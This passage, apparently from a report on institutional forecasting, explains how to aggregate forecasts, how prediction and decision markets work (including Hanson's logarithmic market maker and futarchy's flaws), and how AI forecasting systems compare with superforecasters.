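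An institution with no past scores for its forecasters can look for other signs of accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019) that the best behavioural sign was how often people updated their forecasts.

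Over the first two seasons, the project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes gains of roughly 10% each to recruitment, training and better working conditions (teams and markets), and a further 35% to better ways of combining forecasts. These percentages use different baselines, so they can't be added together.

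### Turning many forecasts into one

If three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90%, the arithmetic mean is 73% and the median is 70%. The median is a sensible default for a group with a few careless members. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that, with thirty forecasts per question from a tournament, medians were generally more accurate than means.

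Another method averages odds. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, so the three forecasts become odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 9. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

*O* = (1.5 × 2.33 × 9)^(1/3) = 3.16

Converting back, *O* / (1 + *O*) gives 76%. Analysts can then push this result towards 0% or 100%, which statisticians call extremising, by raising the odds to a power *a*:

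combined probability = *O*^*a* / (1 + *O*^*a*)

When *a* is 1.5, the odds become 5.61 and the probability 85%. When *a* is 1, nothing changes, and a value below 1 moves the probability towards 50%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derived a formula of this kind with a single adjustable number and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 people.

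The geometric mean of the odds responds more than the arithmetic mean to confident forecasts near 0% or 100%. If one person says 20% and another says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 10.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.8%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only to 10.05%, while the geometric mean gives 1.6%. This greater sensitivity improves the combined forecast if the second person has relevant knowledge, but makes it worse if they typed carelessly. A single answer of 0% would make the result zero, so analysts usually replace such answers with a small number.

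When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the geometric mean of odds can also give probabilities that don't total 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of their odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100% even though one of the outcomes must happen. An institution can rescale the figures to total 100% or use arithmetic means, as Murphy and colleagues did when panelists divided 100% between scenarios.

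The Good Judgment Project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. In the fourth season, its formula for ordinary teams used only the latest 20% of forecasts on each question, and the most accurate person received about 16 times the weight of someone with middling accuracy. Such adjustments can change which method looks better. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment with more than 2,400 people in which prediction markets beat the simple average of poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets once the formula for combining forecasts allowed for recency, past accuracy and overcaution.

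Choosing good forecasters can still matter more than the formula for combining forecasts. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared 139 superforecasters with 430 ordinary forecasters in the fourth season. A plain average of the superforecasters' answers had 15% less error than the full formula applied to the larger group. But finding those superforecasters had taken thousands of volunteers and hundreds of questions over several years.

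### When to push the answer outwards

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why it can be right to move an average forecast towards 0% or 100%, even though this seems to add confidence that nobody expressed. One reason is that random errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. If the best possible estimate is 90%, an error can raise someone's answer by at most 10 points but lower it by as much as 90, so the mean tends to be too low. The median largely avoids this problem.

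The mean and the median can also both be too close to 50% when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and three people each find a different piece of evidence that justifies 70% on its own, so each correctly forecasts 70%. If the pieces are independent, someone who had seen all three should multiply the three odds of 2.33 together, which gives odds of 12.7, or a 93% chance. The mean and median are still 70%, because neither accounts for the agreement between three separate pieces of evidence.

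If all three people had read the same report, 70% would be the right forecast for the group too. Raising the odds to the power 1.5 would give 78%, a worse forecast. The right power in this example is 3 when the evidence is entirely separate and 1 when everyone shares it. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) also concludes that the average forecast of a close-knit team needs little extremizing, while that of people with very different sources needs a lot.

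Good Judgment data fit this pattern. Baron and colleagues found that the best power was 2.43 for the mean forecasts of people who rated themselves as more expert on a question, and 3.08 for those who rated themselves as less expert, presumably because each of the less expert forecasters knew a smaller share of the evidence. The adjustment cut the Brier score by 21% for the more expert group and 29% for the less expert group, whose adjusted score was slightly better. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tested each power on the same questions they used to choose it. By the fourth season, when forecasters worked in teams, the project was using a power of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters.

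*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) also points out that the push should be away from the probability people held before seeing the evidence, which need not be 50%. Suppose a kind of accident has a base rate of 5%, and three people with separate evidence each raise their estimate to 20%. A ministry using the standard formula with a power of 1.5 would lower the 20% to 11%, even though three separate signs of danger justify raising it. Applying the same power to the change from the base rate gives 35%, and if their evidence is fully independent the answer should be 85%.

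*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also warns that the power *a* is an extra number for analysts to adjust, so a value that worked on past questions may not suit new ones. Once an institution has enough resolved questions of its own, it can estimate *a* from them. Until then, it is safer to leave *a* at 1 and show decision-makers the individual forecasts.

### Scoring forecasts about the distant future

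A Brier score for a forecast about 2100 would come too late to be useful to the forecaster. One substitute, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for accurately predicting what another group will say. The organisers recruit two groups of capable forecasters and keep them apart. Each person states a probability and predicts the other group's median. If that median is 12%, a prediction of 10% has a squared error of 0.0004 and a prediction of 40% has one of 0.0784. Because the score depends only on the forecasters' answers, the organisers can pay people the same week.

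If forecasters expect the other group to study the evidence carefully, they have good reason to study it themselves. But the scores reward agreement, even on a wrong answer. If everyone has seen a published estimate of 5%, both groups can score perfectly by repeating it.

The method also penalizes people for using evidence that others lack. A forecaster whose private information justifies 30%, but who expects the other group to say 10%, loses 0.04 by predicting 30%. This encourages people to leave out their separate evidence, which is the main reason to combine forecasts. Letting the groups exchange evidence beforehand would reduce this problem but make it easier for them to settle on a common answer.

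Another approach is to ask forecasters what a panel will say several years from now, when it knows more. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this approach in its question about which scenario of AI progress its panelists will choose in 2030. It can also be used for events that will still be undecided when the panel answers. Suppose forecasters must predict the average probability that the panel will give in 2030 to an AI catastrophe by 2100. A forecaster who believes 30%, and trusts the panel to follow the evidence, should answer 30%, because that belief should already include any change the forecaster can predict. If the same forecaster expects the panel to remain complacent and say 15%, the best answer is 15%. Forecasters are therefore rewarded for reporting their own beliefs only if they trust the future panel's judgement.

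With either approach, an institution can also ask panelists for their own probabilities without scoring them, as the critic of the 2030 question suggested. When a panelist's own probability is far from their prediction of the group's, staff should ask why. The institution can also choose panelists by their scores on shorter-term questions whose outcomes can be checked, so that it doesn't reward only skill at guessing other people's opinions.

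### From months of geopolitics to years of AI

Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions were open for 82 days or less. Even over such short periods, the superforecasters' error was more than three times as large in a question's first week as in its last. In an earlier study, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts struggled to beat simple statistical models, and those who most disliked uncertainty were especially likely to be overconfident in their longer-range forecasts in their own field.

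Many of the project's questions also had usable base rates. One asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20%, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. Sensible use of base rates improves accuracy on average over many questions, but that gives little reassurance to an institution facing one very large risk.

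There may be hardly any base rate for new technology. In 2025 the median expert in a study by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems named in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by then, and that record was little help in predicting what AI would do. The median alone does not show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

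Combining forecasts may also help less on unfamiliar questions. In a tournament on the prospects of new business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining human experts and AI models rarely beat the best single evaluator, and that adding weak ones often made the results worse. This supports keeping records of each evaluator's accuracy more than it supports relying on one person, because an institution seldom knows in advance who the best evaluator will be.

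Training, teamwork and frequent updating seem most likely to carry over to AI questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a company will release a model or a parliament will pass a bill. Researchers tested these methods on similar questions, and an institution can score the forecasts and use the scores to weight its forecasters. Moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100% is riskier. AI experts often read the same papers and test results, so a panel of them may have less independent evidence than its size suggests, and for a question about 2050 nobody has past outcomes from which to estimate how far to move the probability.

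## Running prediction markets and decision markets

A prediction poll needs a formula to combine people's answers, whereas a prediction market combines them through trading. People who disagree with the current price move it by buying or selling, and those who are more confident can stake more.

### Reading a price as a probability

Suppose a health ministry opens a market in a contract that pays $1 if attackers disrupt its hospitals this year. If an official puts the chance at 12%, the contract is worth 12 cents to her on average, so she expects to profit by buying it for less or selling it for more. Trades like these push the price towards the traders' shared estimate of the probability.

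Market prices only loosely match probabilities, partly because a trade ties up money. Suppose a contract on an AI milestone five years away costs 90 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 95. Buying it would return 5.6% on average over the five years, while a savings account paying 4% a year would return 22%. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter about the play-money site Manifold, makes a similar point about long-range markets. Prices close to 0% or 100% on distant questions can therefore stay wrong even when traders recognize the error.

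A market with few traders may produce no trades at all. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, the economist Robin Hanson (2003) imagines a case in which only one person has information about an event and everyone else knows they lack it. Nobody will bet against that person, so the price never reflects the information. Traders in an ordinary market can also win only what others lose, so anyone without special knowledge has a good reason to stay out.

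### Hanson's market maker

Hanson's solution to a shortage of traders is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. A sponsor covers its losses, so someone with relevant information can profit even if nobody else trades. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the logarithmic version.

The program counts the "yes" shares (*y*) and "no" shares (*n*) it has sold. Each share pays 1 if it turns out to be right. The program then calculates a cost function, which *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives in a general form. For a yes-or-no question it is

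*C* = *b* × ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises *C*. The current price of a "yes" share is

*e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)).

Let *b* be 100. Before anyone trades, *C* is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 50%. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, *C* rises to 100 × ln(*e*^0.5 + 1), or 97.4. The trader pays the difference, 28.1, and the price moves to 62%. The shares pay 50 if the event happens, for a profit of 21.9; otherwise the trader loses the 28.1.

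Traders maximize their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect to make 8.2 by buying until the price reaches 70%. Continuing to buy until it reaches 80% cuts the expected profit to 5.4, because the extra shares cost more than the trader expects them to pay out.

The sponsor of this market can lose at most 69.3, however many people trade. Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor's gain or loss depends only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome. If traders push the price almost to 100% and the event happens, the sponsor loses 69.3. If they push it to 90% and the event doesn't happen, the sponsor gains 161. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the general limit on the sponsor's loss as *b* × ln *N* for a market with *N* possible outcomes that start equally likely.

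A sponsor's risk depends on the starting price. If the ministry opens its market at 8%, it could lose 253 in a year with an attack, but its average loss will be at most about 28 if 8% is the right starting estimate.

The choice of *b* decides how easily one person can move the price, as the table shows for a market that starts at 50%.

| *b* | Cost of 50 "yes" shares | New price | Most the sponsor can lose |
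|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.1 | 99.3% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 28.1 | 62.2% | 69.3 |
| 1,000 | 25.3 | 51.2% | 693.1 |

Raising the liquidity parameter *b* makes it harder for one careless trader to badly distort the forecast, but if *b* is large, a few well-informed people with small budgets may barely move the forecast either.

Hanson preferred the logarithmic rule because it also handles combinations of events cheaply. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If each question starts at 50% and *b* is 100, a single market covering all the combinations can lose at most 693, the same as ten separate markets combined. The rule lets a trader bet that an attack will follow if a hacking model is released, without changing the market's probability of a release. But the prices can become very hard to calculate as the number of questions grows.

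IARPA, which funded the Good Judgment Project, also paid for two markets of this kind. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes the first, DAGGRE, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and had about 300 users a month and 100 open questions on foreign events. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology, and its organisers planned for ten times as many users and questions.

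### Decision markets and futarchy

An institution can also use prices to choose between options. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each option, with a rule that turns their prices into a decision. For example, a government might want to know whether a licensing rule would prevent major AI accidents. One contract pays $1 if an accident happens after the government adopts the rule, and buyers get a refund if the government doesn't adopt it. The other pays $1 if an accident happens without the rule, and buyers get a refund if the government does adopt it. The simplest decision rule is to pick the option whose contract has the lower price, because a lower price implies that traders think an accident is less likely.

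Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and later futarchy, a form of government based on them. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) describes a system in which voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A company could use the same idea to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive, with its share price as the measure of success.

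### When the price reflects the reason for the choice

The main objection is that a conditional price may reflect the reasons for choosing an option rather than its effects. In the earlier licensing example, accurate market prices would be 25 cents with the rule and 16 cents without it, because the government usually adopts the rule when models are dangerous. Officials who treated that difference as the rule's effect would reject a rule that works.

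The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the market make the decision, so that officials' private fears play no part, is not enough to avoid this problem. The post's example is a market in two coins. Each contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails.

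Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect somebody to find out before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and buyers will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it and buyers will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market and arranged for the truth about coin B to come out a day before the close. Coin B's price soon reached 90%, but the revelation corrected the prices before the organiser had to choose, so no harm was done. Dynomight therefore proposed another version, in which each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals what coin B is.

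Closure and revelation are equally likely to come first. If traders don't mind risk, a fair price *x* for coin B before either happens must satisfy

*x* = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41*x*),

where 0.41*x* is the chance of a refund times its size. This gives 74 cents, well above coin A's 60. Half the time, then, the market closes early and the organiser flips the worse coin. The mistake costs only one percentage point here, but the same calculation prices a trick coin with a 50% chance of heads at 67 cents, and choosing that over coin A gives up ten points.

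In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are biased in both of these cases, but says organisers can avoid the cause, which is new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. He recommends announcing the time of a decision just before making it, and letting people who have the decision-maker's information trade. If the timing is uncertain, he recommends holding a market before each possible decision date and including waiting as an option.

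A company board that votes on a fixed date could probably follow this advice. A government with secret test results on an AI model would struggle, because the people who have seen the results would have to bet on a decision they are helping to make. Without these safeguards, officials can still do what Dynomight recommends and use conditional prices as one piece of evidence, treated with the same scepticism as a correlation.

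### Choosing at random some of the time

In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight also describes a fix that works regardless of what officials know. Before trading starts, the government promises to roll a 20-sided die. If the die lands on 1 to 19, the government refunds every bet and chooses the policy however it likes, with the market prices available to it. If the die lands on 20, the government chooses the policy by coin toss and the bets stand.

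Traders then care only about cases in which a coin toss sets the policy, so the choice of policy is no longer evidence of how dangerous the models are. In the licensing example, dangerous and mild models are equally likely. The price with licensing would be 17.5 cents, the average of a 30% risk and a 5% risk, and the price without it would be 25 cents, the average of 40% and 10%. The 7.5-point gap is the rule's true average effect.

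With this repair, the government makes the wrong choice one time in 40. For licensing, that adds about 0.2 percentage points to the average risk of an accident, which seems worth accepting to learn whether the rule works. Persuading a minister to decide a safety law by coin toss, and stick to the result, would be much harder. Dynomight suggests the method for choosing which medical trials to fund, but hopes NATO would never decide on a no-fly zone this way. Elections can sometimes replace the coin toss, because chance largely decides the winner when a vote is very close. Hanson has suggested contracts that count only in that case.

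Random choice also leaves traders with little to gain, because each contract counts only one time in 40. Organisers can compensate by raising the payoffs. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether published studies would hold up when repeated. If the organisers have a 5% chance of repeating a study, they multiply its payoffs by 20.

Raising the stakes like this also removes a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only forecasts about the chosen option are tested, so a trader can sometimes profit by getting a particular option chosen. Suppose the market correctly gives option A an 80% chance of success and puts option B at 50%, but the last trader knows that B's chance is 75%. If the trader moves B to 75%, the institution picks A and refunds the bets on B, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader moves B to 81%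 instead, the institution picks B, and with *b* at 100 the trader can expect to make 12 by misleading it.

Now suppose the institution picks the lower-priced option 5% of the time and multiplies the payoffs on it by 20. Payoffs on the other option, picked 95% of the time, rise by about 5%. The honest forecast then earns 13.1 on average, while the lie still earns 12. But the honest trader must be able to cover a loss of 1,386 if the institution picks B and it fails, which would deter most people. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a 2014 proof established that this kind of rule restores the incentive to forecast honestly only if every option has some chance of being chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores a way to avoid the waste of sometimes choosing the lower-priced option. Experts are paid to forecast proxies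 that people can observe whatever the institution decides.

Organisations that issue cryptocurrencies have experimented with futarchy, using the price of their own token as the measure of success. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists ways a proposer can raise the price of the "pass" contract without adding matching value. It concludes that such systems still need human reviewers, so an institution can't leave its decisions entirely to the market.

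### How accurate markets have been

Much of the early evidence favours ordinary prediction markets. In Hanson's 2003 summary, the Iowa election market came closer to the result than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8, even though the official forecasters worked later and could see the markets' prices. With only eight forecasts, however, the markets would win at least six about 14% of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

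Yagudin and colleagues also cite Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz's 2015 study of markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets improved on expert forecasts at all three, with up to 25% less squared error. At Siemens, a market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the planning tools indicated it could be met. Yagudin and colleagues warn that forecasting software has improved greatly since most of these trials, so a new market would have stronger competition.

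Buckley and Doyle (2017), in *Evidencing the Forecasting Performance of Predication Markets*, ran a market in which undergraduates predicted the tax changes in a national budget. They report that the market forecast the changes better than tax practitioners with 2 to 30 years' experience. Most of the relevant information was public, so the market's advantage probably came more from combining opinions than from uncovering private information.

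The US intelligence agencies ran the largest test for government use, a play-money market with several hundred regular traders. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 written intelligence reports and posted them as questions. The reports used phrases like "we cannot rule out", so five experienced analysts estimated the probability that each report implied. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. When the analysts allowed for events since publication, the reports' error fell only to 0.394, so the market's fresher information did not explain most of its lead.

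Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, replied that the comparison was too weak to support this conclusion. The readers had written down their own forecasts before opening the reports, and these correlated strongly with what they then claimed to find in the reports. The study may therefore have tested the accuracy of five readers as much as that of the reports. The readers' initial forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188. After reading the reports they scored 0.150, slightly better than the market, though the difference could be chance.

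Mandel's objection seems right, and neither method did well in absolute terms. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. A forecaster who knew that rate in advance and gave it as the answer to every question would have scored about 0.15. The market gave 15 events a probability of around 70%, but only four of them happened. Mandel proposed a cleaner test, in which some analysts would answer questions by their usual methods while others traded on the same questions.

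### Public markets and questions about AI

In 2003 Hanson considered anti-gambling laws the main barrier to real-money markets, but American law has since loosened. In 2024 a federal court let Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, offer contracts on elections, and the commission dropped its appeal in May 2025. Polymarket, a rival, had shut out American customers after the commission fined it $1.4 million in 2022, but in 2025 it bought a licensed exchange to return to the American market. At the end of 2025 several states were still fighting in court over sports contracts, which they regarded as unlicensed gambling.

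Polymarket's contracts on the winner of the 2024 presidential election drew more than $3 billion in trades. Its contracts on AI, such as which company's model would lead a public ranking at the end of a month, drew far less.

Markets on AI questions are especially open to insider trading, because a company's staff may know weeks ahead when it will release a model and how well the model performs. Their trades make the price more accurate, which helps a ministry that only wants the forecast. But outsiders who keep losing to insiders will stop trading, and an employee who has bet that a release will be delayed has a reason to delay it.

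People may also trade to mislead whoever reads the price. Suppose a company wants a ministry to think that an event with a 50% chance is 80% likely. In a market with *b* at 100, it would have to put up 92 but would lose only 22 on average. If these are dollars, that is far less than the cost of a licensing rule. Hanson has long argued that manipulation is not a serious problem. Anyone who notices the false price can expect to make those 22 by correcting it, and the company then has to pay again. The Manifold newsletter disagrees, citing an experiment on the site and noting that some people can afford to keep losing. The risk in a particular market probably depends on how many informed traders are watching it, and obscure AI questions may have hardly any.

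### A market or a poll?

In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, team polls beat the markets only when a formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters. An institution can use this formula only after it has scored its forecasters on enough questions. Until then, a market has the advantage of letting people who think they know more stake more. Those who are wrong about this lose money, and influence with it.

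The market maker itself is cheap. With *b* at 100 and each unit worth a dollar, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931 across 100 yes-or-no questions that start at 50%. DAGGRE paid its users $3,000 a month, regardless of performance. Writing questions, settling outcomes and the participants' own time usually cost much more, but a poll requires all of these too.

Polls are easier for most people to use than markets because a participant only has to type in a probability, while a trader also has to decide how much to stake and when to sell. Yagudin and colleagues found market software clumsy and noted that few employees have practice at stating probabilities, which further shrinks an already small group of traders. A market price also doesn't show how much people disagree or why. Traders profit from keeping what they know to themselves until they have bet on it, whereas members of a forecasting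 team have good reason to share it.

A poll with written reasons is therefore the better choice for a ministry with 15 security specialists. A market makes more sense for a large organisation whose staff each know a little about many projects, especially if managers can't tell in advance who knows what. Even there, staff may hesitate to bet openly against a project their own manager has promised to finish, so the organisation should let them trade anonymously.

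## Using AI systems as forecasters

Panels and markets take time to set up, and people can answer only a limited number of questions. AI systems can answer the same questions within minutes. On short-term questions, the best of them are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

### From a question to a probability

The health ministry might ask an AI system whether cyberattacks will force its hospitals to cancel at least 5,000 appointments this year. A language model breaks this into smaller questions, such as how many intrusions the ministry recorded in earlier years, and writes search queries for each. The system runs the searches, discards old or irrelevant pages and summarizes the rest. Several models, or several runs of one model, each write out their reasoning and give a probability. The system then combines these estimates and corrects the result for its past errors.

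The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes a leading system of this kind, built by the company Cassi AI. In Cassi's version, a further model analyses the others' reasoning to produce the final forecast. Prompts can be quite simple. Metaculus, a forecasting website, instructs its own test programs, or bots, to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be yes, and one way it could turn out to be no. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

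Several estimates are better than one because the same model can give different answers to the same question. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran one system eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 38% of them its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. In a larger test, the average of four systems' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125, against 0.130 for the best single system (lower is better).

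The correction at the end resembles the formula for extremising a group's forecast. If *O* is the odds the system gives, then

corrected odds = *B* × *O*^*a*,

where analysts choose *a* and *B* to fit past questions. *B* corrects a general lean towards yes or no. Suppose events given 90% have happened 80% of the time, and events given 10% have happened 20% of the time. Then *B* is 1 and *a* is about 0.63, so a new forecast of 95% becomes 87%.

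Eleven analyses of Metaculus bots, dated October 2024 to May 2026, suggest that the choice of model made the biggest difference at first. By autumn 2025 nearly all competitors used a leading model, and the software around it began to account for differences in their scores. The top five bots' advantage over a bare model equalled about nine months of progress in the models. Prize winners typically made about 28 calls to a model per question, and the others about seven. The call counts come from a survey of 39 bot makers, so they can't show that extra calls caused the better scores.

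### Tests on questions nobody can answer yet

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly puts new questions to AI systems and scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that a model cannot have learned these outcomes in training. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The institute compares the AI systems with 39 superforecasters, who answered a set of questions once, in July 2024.

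Because the AI systems and the people answered different questions, the institute adjusts their scores for question difficulty. On questions from markets, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. A score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the market, and a negative score means the forecaster beat it.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, extrapolated a trend to project that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, about four months ahead of that date, the institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had matched them on database questions in May, and Cassi's system had now passed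 them on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. The institute called this likely parity rather than a lead because the margins of error overlap.

Metaculus compares its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters who answer the same new questions at the same time. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did.

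| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an almost exact tie. When people and bots competed individually, professionals still took the top four places. The choice of bots matters too, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An institution should therefore combine only a few systems with good records.

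### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with forecasts people made on a single occasion in 2024. Those people mostly worked alone and barely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The company also complains that decision-makers don't ask the kind of questions ForecastBench uses, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

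Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and one older model's answers matched those prices almost perfectly. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and relied heavily on websites that track market prices. The company says superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year, so the comparison rests on few cases.

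In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's data to check the objection that AI systems copy market prices. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by submitting the price they had been shown. Cassi's system (adjusted score −0.022) and the superforecasters (−0.017) beat even the market's price on the due date, which was more accurate than the older price they had seen. Copying therefore can't explain Cassi's result, the best by an AI system, though it may explain many of the others.

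The complaint about old human forecasts mostly doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the professionals face the same new questions as the bots. The results don't show how well either group updates its forecasts over several months, and most of the questions resolve within a few months. A ministry that wants forecasts for its own decisions should run a small comparison of bots and human forecasters on questions it faces.

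### Past questions and leaked answers

Live tests are slow, so developers often test systems on questions that have already been settled. This lets them try many versions in a day, but the system must not have access to the answers. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or a search may return a page written or edited after the event.

Even a little leakage can distort comparisons between systems. If a system with a true Brier score of 0.15 finds the answers to 5% of the questions and gets those exactly right, its score improves to 0.1425. That improvement is more than half the gap that Liptay and colleagues found between the best and second-best of the leading models they tested.

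To keep later information out of search results, Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,000 web pages for each of 1,417 questions from October 2025, and let systems search only those pages. They also chose models whose training data ended before that month. One newer model, trained on data up to January 2026, appeared to use later information. FutureSearch, the company where they work, also warns that a model trained closer to the date of the questions has more recent news in its training data, so it can search more effectively even if that data includes none of the outcomes. This makes it hard to compare models with different training dates fairly on past questions.

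Saved evidence also lets researchers see why a forecast failed without being swayed by what happened later. In one case, a Nigerian university union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president threatened that the next strike would be total. The systems forecast whether the union would declare another nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of the year. The best single system gave this a 72% chance. A more elaborate system gave it 30%, because negotiations were making progress and the union usually allowed the government several weeks' grace. The union suspended its action and later signed an agreement.

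Human experts reviewed 130 of the first system's worst forecasts. They judged most to be of high quality but found serious reasoning errors in 24. Many of the errors involved misjudging leaders' incentives or whether leaders would carry out their threats.

### What changes when forecasts are cheap

The elaborate system in that test cost $1.68 per question. At that rate, updating 100 forecasts every day for a year would cost a ministry about $61,000. Commercial prices can be higher. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a single forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, the same year of updates would cost $292,000.

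Because AI forecasts cost little, an institution can ask about many parts of a problem instead of one narrow question. The health ministry could get a forecast for each hospital, each type of attack and each possible precaution, and ask which facts would change the answers. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision-makers need this kind of exploration because they can seldom act on one probability alone. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but the argument is also consistent with the earlier complaints about forecasting tournaments.

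Cheap forecasts may also help institutions estimate a decision's effect, which a conditional forecast doesn't show by itself. In the licensing example, officials needed separate forecasts for dangerous and mild AI models. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI system could cover them all for about $1,700 at the lower price. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Nobody has yet shown how well the combined forecasts measure causal effects. Researchers at the institute are testing this in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

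AI can also draft questions, resolution criteria and scenarios. Good Judgment already uses it to write questions and reports. People still need to check the drafts. Liptay and colleagues dropped 82 of their original 1,499 questions because of faults such as ambiguous criteria and bad timing.

### Forethought's proposals

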